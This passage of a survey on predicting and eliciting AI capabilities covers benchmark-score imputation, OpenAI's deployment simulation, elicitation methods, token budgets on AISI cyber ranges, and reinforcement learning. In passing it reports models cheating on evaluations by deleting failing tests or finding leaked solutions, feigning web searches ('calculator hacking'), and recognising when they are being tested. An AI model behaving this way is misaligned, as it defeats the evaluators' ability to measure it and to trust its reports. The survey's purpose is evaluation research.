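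Ruan and colleagues fitted these equations to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent working through a task in steps. They also predicted how much two known elicitation techniques would help stronger models, one of which is asking the model to reason step by step. The approach cannot predict the gain from a technique that nobody has tried.

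Public tables of scores are now much larger but mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found a published score for only 23% of the cells. They fill each gap with a sum:

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + two-factor correction

The model's offset is how far its known scores lie above or below average, and the benchmark's offset reflects how easy the benchmark is. The correction allows for models that are stronger in some fields than in others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compute the sum on a stretched scale and convert it back to an ordinary score. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. If two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, their order in the completed table was correct 92% of the time.

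In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using only scores from models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five scores revealed and 2.57 with ten. Both medians understate the error because they include the revealed scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are automatically zero, and about three quarters of the real predictions have errors larger than the median.

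*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies a similar test to agents, in which each row of the table is a model together with its scaffold. The median error across 54 measures was 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the regularity extends beyond question-and-answer tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch combines scores from 41 benchmarks and works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that were tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method. The scale is arbitrary, and according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

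Epoch AI converts an index value into an expected score by fitting a logistic curve to the results on each benchmark, the same kind of curve, σ(a(θ − b)), that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for capability. When the curve is steep, a small error in the index changes the expected score a lot. If the steepness a is 0.5, a model at the midpoint b would score 50%, and one three index points higher would score 82%.

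The index correlates strongly with nearly all benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that this is expected because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. A fair test of prediction has to leave the target benchmark out of the calculation.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

Suppose scores on the tested and untested tasks have a correlation of 0.9, and both are measured in standard deviations. The tested score then accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the untested score. The remaining 19% corresponds to a residual standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends about 0.85 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

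This can be a wide range in percentage points. If models' scores on the untested task have a standard deviation of 20 points and the prediction for a new model is 40%, the interval runs from 23% to 57%. The model would have about a one in eight chance of scoring above 50%, a level that a developer might consider dangerous.

Zhu obtained almost exactly this accuracy when predicting each of four "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work, from the other eleven benchmarks in the table. The factors explained 81% of the variance, with a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations. A plain average of the other scores did nearly as well, at 77%. But the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four at once.

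Part of this accuracy comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in Zhu's data. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Release decisions usually concern models close in date to their rivals, and correlations within such a group may be lower. When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty range for that drop included zero.

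A score can lie above even the top of its 95% interval, and about one in 40 should. If a developer estimated 20 dangerous abilities this way and the errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one score would lie above its interval. Large errors are also more common than a normal distribution implies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few large errors would dominate the average.

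These intervals also assume that the elicitation method stays the same. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model, typically the one its developer emphasises, so their method estimates the score under the usual procedure, S(M, e₀), rather than reachable capability. Even a perfect prediction of GPT-4 Turbo's original score on buffer overflows would not have shown how well the model did with a better scaffold.

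### Models unlike the earlier ones

All of these methods rely on correlations between abilities in earlier models. If most models that are good at chemistry are also good at mathematics, a low mathematics score predicts a low chemistry score. A developer could break that pattern by training a small model mainly on chemistry, and the predicted chemistry score would then be too low.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a mild example of such differences. It describes one large common factor and a second, much smaller one that separates models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and mathematics. The second factor was barely distinguishable from noise in Epoch's data, and the remaining factors were consistent with noise. But the analysis could only find patterns among models that already existed.

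Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a prediction's reliability depends on how many scores are available for the model and the benchmark, and on whether the table contains similar models, related benchmarks and recent releases. They use this information to estimate the probability that each prediction is trustworthy and to give it a 90% interval. They calibrate the intervals on known scores, so the 90% figure holds only if errors on the new model resemble errors on the old ones, which nobody can check in advance for a model trained in an unfamiliar way.

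Fine-tuning can also help predict what larger models will be able to do. A weak model may do no better than chance on a task that a larger successor will handle well, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training on the task makes the improvement appear in smaller models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve to predict when models without that training would rise above chance. On four standard benchmarks, they could sometimes predict this for models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method needs training data for the task, so it helps only with abilities that someone has already thought of.

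### Tasks that no model has taken

In most of these studies, an "untested" task is one that other models have been tested on but the new model has not. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. Abilities that people discover only after release have no benchmark, so the table of scores has no column for them.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by describing the tasks themselves. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate what a question demands, for example in logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other people's minds. Each rubric uses a scale from 0 to "5 or above". They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained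 a predictor that estimates from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

Zhou and colleagues measured the predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

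| Withheld when training the predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Withholding whole benchmarks most closely resembles the situation of a user with an unadvertised purpose. The predictor still did much better than guessing, and better than two alternatives that used the text of the questions. But its AUROC dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in their data, which contained few extremely hard questions and many benchmarks whose demands overlapped little. The most capable model they tested was OpenAI's o1, and the study does not show whether the predictor would work as well on later models.

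The method also produces an ability profile for each model, which is easy to mistake for a set of limits. Zhou and colleagues define ability as the level at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model will sometimes succeed above that level. For example, they would predict that a model with an ability of 2 on some scale will fail a question that demands level 4, but it could still succeed. The best models succeeded on a substantial share of questions at the top of the scale.

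To draw a complete curve for each model, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to stabilise a curve when hard questions are scarce, but it means that the part of the curve showing where a strong model stops succeeding comes partly from an assumption.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

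A prediction about "reasoning" or "biology" also depends on the benchmark measuring what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what matters* (Zhu, Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of it. When comparing models, 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Zhou and colleagues' ratings show that a benchmark's label can mislead. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but also depends considerably on several other abilities, so a model could fail the questions because it lacks knowledge. The questions in several benchmarks for reasoning about time are too similar in difficulty to distinguish moderate ability from great ability. A tester who took scores on these benchmarks at face value might conclude that a model lacked a skill it had.

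The meaning of a score also depends on how abilities combine, as Jo and Wilson show. Most evaluations average over questions, which treats every question as equally informative. An alternative from educational testing treats capability as a set of separate skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, so someone who can only add will usually get it wrong. Similarly, a model might score close to zero on a dangerous task that needs five skills because it lacks one of them. A model that lacked all five would get the same score, but an expert user could complete the task only with the first model, by supplying the missing skill.

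Being able to predict scores on a benchmark also doesn't show what the benchmark measures. Zhu ran two standard checks on the economic benchmarks and got conflicting results. The benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which suggests that they measure much the same thing as the academic tests. But several factors predicted their scores slightly better than a single average did, which suggests that one general score misses something. That advantage disappeared with a different type of statistical model. Zhu adds that both checks use only leaderboard scores, so neither shows whether those scores predict performance in real professional work.

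### Simulating ordinary use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which is probably the strongest form of testing on ordinary use so far. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. A grading model flags replies that contain misbehavior, and the share flagged is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

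The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including banned sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

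The study compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. Among categories whose real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, against 54% for the usual test. This comparison covers only banned content, because the usual test does not exist for the other categories. With those categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

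The forecasts of actual rates were less precise. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real figure. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

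Real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

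For the broadband company's support chatbot, this method would be clearly better than using 1,000 old tickets. It could estimate how often the next version of the model would give ordinary customers a harmful answer. Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and their predictions were correct in 63.9% of cases.

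Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the rate of harmful answers in ordinary traffic is the product of two numbers:

rate = share of conversations that seek the harmful help × chance that the model gives it

Suppose that one conversation in 100 million comes from someone competent who wants help with a weapon, and that the model always provides it. The rate of harmful help would look negligible, even though a single success may be enough to cause serious harm. A sample of 1.3 million conversations would have about a 1.3% chance of including such a person. Nearly every sample would therefore give the same result as for a model that could not provide such help.

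The conversations in the sample also differ from those a determined user would have. OpenAI excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from its API, which people use to build their own scaffolds. The simulation produces only one new reply, to a message written for an older model. Someone seeking forbidden help would read that reply, change the request and try again. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early trials with several simulated turns, but those trials concerned rates in ordinary traffic.

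Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate. This would make rare failures easier to find, but only if earlier users had written something that triggers them. The old conversations may not reveal a new model's abilities if nobody had reason to ask an older model for them.

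## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the elicitation

Predictions from tables of benchmark scores are based on one way of running each model. Researchers can test how much the scores depend on that choice by keeping the model M fixed and measuring its score, S(M, e), under several elicitation procedures e. The difference between the default score and the best score they find is a lower bound on the elicitation gap, since a procedure they did not try might do better.

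### Methods in order of cost

Prompting takes the least effort of these methods. Without changing the model's weights, a tester can make the instructions clearer, ask for a plan before the answer, or put a few solved examples before the question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to adapt the prompt to each model if they want its best performance. It notes that a poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what a model could do with a suitable one.

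Longer reasoning costs more because users pay for every token the model writes. It often helps, but only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 competition mathematics problems with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell, so a tester who used only the largest budget would have missed both models' best scores. The leading models are much larger and may behave differently.

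Making many attempts at a task helps only if someone or something can pick out a good one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by letting six models resubmit answers up to 999 times per run on five benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model learned whether its answer was right in half of the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 without it. This feedback made no significant difference on three of the other benchmarks.

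Even the gains without feedback depend on the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, and when they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones would therefore get less than the full gain. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

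Tools and scaffolds let a model run a program, read the error message and try again. A scaffold can also replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary, so that the model can keep working past the length of text it can take in at once. A good scaffold takes skill and many experiments to build, but little of either to copy. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that once people know how to build a scaffold, it spreads freely.

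In supervised fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on examples of the task done well, which changes the weights. Fine-tuning can defeat precautions that hold up against prompting. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing some of the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning requires examples, and as Barnett and Thiergart observe, nobody can train a model on examples of a security flaw that humans have never discovered.

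Reinforcement learning doesn't need solved examples. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires a reliable checker and at least an occasional success, because a model that always fails earns no reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning is usually the most expensive method, since the model has to generate many attempts, but ranking the methods by cost is only approximate. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Fine-tuning a small model could easily cost less than that.

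### AISI's protocol

Testers will understate what a model can do if they do too little elicitation, and overstate it if they try many procedures on the same tasks and report the best score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist that addresses both errors.

Researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. Then they find and fix gross failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might improve its performance. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats its advice on the more creative parts as provisional.

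To avoid tuning to the test, evaluators keep the tasks they tune on separate from the tasks they report. AISI's protocol requires researchers to avoid such leakage. The International Network, which refers readers to that protocol for details, recommends splitting the tasks three ways:

| Set | Typical size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the model's responses |
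| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and other choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The final score, once tuning is over |

But the split makes it harder to show that a model can't do something. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a tester explores on 5, tunes on 70 and reports the score on the other 25. If the model fails all 25 evaluation tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. With 100 evaluation tasks, that upper limit would be 3%. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous ability therefore need many more tasks than those who only want to compare two prompts. The network treats the split's percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

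Separate task sets also don't correct for too little elicitation. If nobody on the team thinks of the right scaffold, the model will do badly on all three sets. The network advises teams to read transcripts of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to record every setting they tried and discarded. Outsiders can then see which procedures the result covers.

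Successful runs need the same scrutiny. Models sometimes find the answers online, delete a test that their program fails, or come across solution files left in the test environment. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scoring these runs as failures makes sense for measuring the skill that the task was meant to test. But finding an unintended shortcut is also an ability that could matter in a real attack. Two teams could therefore report different scores from the same transcripts without either making a mistake.

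### The size of the gap

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common unit for gains from different methods. The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the model's training computation to get the same improvement without the method. If M_C is a model trained with computation C, e₀ the default procedure and e the improved one, the gain is the number g for which

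S(M_gC, e₀) = S(M_C, e)

AISI describes the benefits of elicitation techniques as comparable to five to twenty times more training computation. If each tenfold increase in training computation added 10 points to a score, a scaffold that added 7 points would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5, and one that added 13 points would have a gain of about 20. A developer who tests only the default procedure may therefore be judging a model as if it had been trained with a twentieth to a fifth of the computation it had.

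The unit can mislead when extra training barely helps with a task. If a tenfold increase in training adds only one point, a method that adds three points is equivalent to three tenfold increases, a gain of 1,000. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for a gain of that size from specialised data. Readers can't tell from such a number how much the model improved at the task unless they also know the slope of the training curve.

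In Barnett and Thiergart's example of Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tasks rose by 95 points to 100%. The new scaffold accounted for 66 of those points and the extra attempts for 29. The benchmark had no harder tasks left, so even this result does not show the limit of the model's ability. Google's later system, Big Sleep, gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

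Large gaps persist with stronger models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (its term for the software around the model) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like one, which is reasonable for ranking models from different companies, but that score understates what Astra could do by at least 37 points.

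Elsewhere the gap can be close to zero. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and averaged the gains across the six models:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
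| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues used simple, general methods throughout, with no special scaffold for any benchmark, and they present their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

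### Cyber tasks as the token budget grows

AISI has published a series of experiments on cyber tasks that mainly vary the number of tokens a model may use. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. The security company Irregular ran similar tests on its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was above 10 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

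Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens, but the pattern has no clear point at which a tester should stop.

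Irregular proposes judging budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Successes can be affordable even when they are rare. If a model succeeds in 2% of its runs and each run costs $10, a success costs $500 on average, which many individuals can afford.

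AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found similar growth on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Getting this gain took no particular technical skill, so any bound on what people can do with a model has to allow for it, for novices as well as experts.

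A fixed token budget hides more success on long tasks than on short ones. The number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, both in AISI's data on cyber tasks and in data on software tasks from METR, another research organisation that tests AI models. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, and testers could easily have concluded that the models were incapable of finishing the range.

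The token budget also changes estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models, the horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. With the larger budget, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder, instead of every 67 to 91.

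AISI says it used the lower limit because the models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. This kept the measurements comparable between models, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understated what the models could do. A score from such a test can be useful for tracking progress but a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe.

AISI's latest results, from December 2026, come from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with several layers of protection and no deliberately planted attack route. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed,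 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra would have done much worse with a smaller token budget. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so at least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit from March. Its fastest run cost about $50, or more than 20 million tokens at the same price per token. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model would probably never have succeeded, and a tester might have concluded that it could not do the task at all.

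The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and some Windows protections were inactive. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. But AISI may also have understated what the models could do, since it noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing the model could improve the results. The successes are therefore strong evidence that the models were highly capable in this simulation, but weak evidence about what a criminal could do against a defended company with the public version of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it did not succeed under AISI's procedure.

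### Where the gains level off

If performance stopped improving at some token budget, testers could measure it there and treat the result as a practical ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues looked for such plateaus. They counted a curve as flat if, at the largest budget they tested, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

By this measure, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, but none had levelled off on TerminalBench by 10 million. All ten models that took AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million, as were three of the five models on The Last Ones at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got as far as it could, while Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

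AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as it can when it runs a program. Extra computation may help less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. If so, performance is more likely to plateau on laboratory tasks whose results take weeks than on hacking tasks. This explanation fits the data so far, but AISI lists it as an open question.

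*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated each system's solutions at different budgets on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Every system kept improving throughout the range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget peaked early and then declined.

The baseline was a system that repeatedly starts from scratch and keeps its best solution. With ten times the tokens, it makes ten times as many independent attempts, so the odds that the best solution comes from the larger set of attempts are 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points. An agent that gains more than 400 points from the same increase is making good use of its earlier work. The agents lost this advantage at large budgets, so an evaluator with money left might do better to start fresh runs than to extend old ones.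 That requires a way to recognise the best solution, which not every user has.

Even a flat curve is evidence only about the procedure that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues stress that weak gains in their experiments do not rule out larger ones with other scaffolds, tools or ways of dividing the tokens. A plateau can also come from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. Testers who find a plateau have good reason to stop giving that scaffold more tokens, but a better scaffold may still be worth looking for.

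### Whether newer models need less elicitation

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought the capabilities of future models might be easier to elicit, because developers would train the models to act as agents and the models would depend less on special scaffolds. They called this prediction very uncertain. Evidence since then supports it for simple tasks, but elicitation has come to matter more on hard tasks.

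McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six benchmarks. On four of them, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. But newer models also solved more tasks on all six, and on most benchmarks the additional tasks tended to be harder. Harder tasks often need large token budgets, so a small budget is enough to show what a new model can do on the old tasks but misses much of what it can newly do.

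According to AISI, extra tokens rarely made much difference to cyber results before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from errors. Recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. An evaluator who learned from earlier models that a few million tokens were enough would now stop tests far too soon.

Goemans and colleagues describe a similar split for scaffolds. Basic tools and prompts add less as models become more competent, while elaborate systems with many tools and several cooperating agents can add more when built around a strong model. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so testers cannot assume that a newer model can do everything an older one could.

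### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

An experiment that uses reinforcement learning may not measure the original model. The trained model's score shows abilities the original already had if training only made them more reliable. But training may also add abilities, in which case the score measures a new model, and the original might have been unable to do the task.

Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities reliable. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence for this view. After training, models often solve more problems on the first try but fewer when given many tries, so the range of problems they can solve at all seems to shrink. The view also has a theoretical basis, because the training rewards only solutions the model has already produced and so has nothing to reinforce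 on a problem the model never solves.

Wang and colleagues argue that reliability on small steps can add up to a new ability. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with a probability of

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

Training that raises the success rate on each step to 70% gives

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The model goes from almost never solving the problem to solving it one time in six, although it has learned no new kind of step.

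They tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma language models on four invented algebraic systems that the models could not have memorised. They trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, because it maximises the average reward and can weaken a less common skill while improving a more common one.

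The experiment explains how the improvement can happen, but whether it counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 per attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time. Yet someone who made 1,000 attempts and could recognise a correct answer would have a 91% chance of getting one, so for that person the untrained model could already solve the problem.

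This argument is weaker for longer problems. For ten steps, the original model would need about 169,000 attempts on average and the trained one about 35. Beyond some length, the trained model can solve problems that the original could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. A tester who wants to know what people could achieve with access to the weights therefore has to run the training. She should also keep testing the original model, since training may have weakened some skills.

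### Asking who is eliciting, with what and for how long

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI sort the ways of getting more capability from a finished model into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developers and testers do not have, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware.

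The distinction is useful because some of these gains are easier to test than others. Testers can buy more computation and plot how performance changes, and Goemans and colleagues consider forecasts most promising for this kind of gain. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate because it depends on what someone will invent. Asset gain is the hardest to estimate. A company cannot measure what its model would do with software flaws that only an intelligence service knows about, though it could ask such a service to run the test. But only the few groups that hold an asset can benefit from it, so a bound for ordinary users does not need to include asset gain.

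These gains also narrow the lead of the best models. In one of their examples, a new way of combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If a developer restricts access to a powerful model but people can freely download a weaker one, extra computation may make up part of the difference. A test of the weaker model at its default settings would not reveal this.

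Goemans and colleagues think the absolute ceiling of a model's capability is becoming too elusive to serve as a standard. They would instead base testing on particular threats and ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This is close to reachable capability, C(M, B), with time made explicit. For the broadband company's chatbot, the actor might be a customer with a chat window, $500 and a month. For the developer of the underlying model, it might be a criminal group with programmers, a rented cluster of computers and two years.

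Experiments can approach an answer to this question, which is its main advantage over asking for the absolute ceiling. But testers have to choose which actor to assume, and a careless choice can make almost any model look safe. A fixed dollar budget also buys more each year, because token prices fall and published scaffolds improve. Goemans and colleagues concede that, even with this standard, developers may not anticipate everything people will get from their models. They suggest retesting released models when new techniques appear.

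They also discuss the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, relied on a model at or near the frontier, so tests of the model itself remain informative. They accept this, but reply that better elicitation lets more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest attainable level stays the same. For claims about misuse potential, the number of people matters as much as the highest level, so testing with more than one budget is still necessary.

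### How often papers describe their elicitation

Readers can use a negative result only if they know how the testers ran the model. *Frontier Lag* audits how often academic papers provide this information. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, from 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026.

Most of these papers leave out basic facts. Only 18.4% of those available in full stated when the evaluation took place. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis often cannot tell whether the result comes from a leading model with tools or from a small one that answered immediately.

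The models also tended to be weak for their time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best model then available, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. But the audit had to estimate the date of most evaluations. In the 746 papers that stated the date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect the estimates. The audit did not repeat any evaluation with a stronger model or better elicitation, so it does not show how many negative results would change.

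Small shortfalls could add up. If a paper's test falls short in nine respects, such as the model's tier, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold, and each shortfall leaves 95% of the achievable performance, the test would show 63% of it. If each leaves 90%, the test would show 39%. This calculation assumes that the shortfalls act independently, but in practice one can compensate for another, as when extra reasoning makes up for a missing tool.

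## Experiments with hidden abilities

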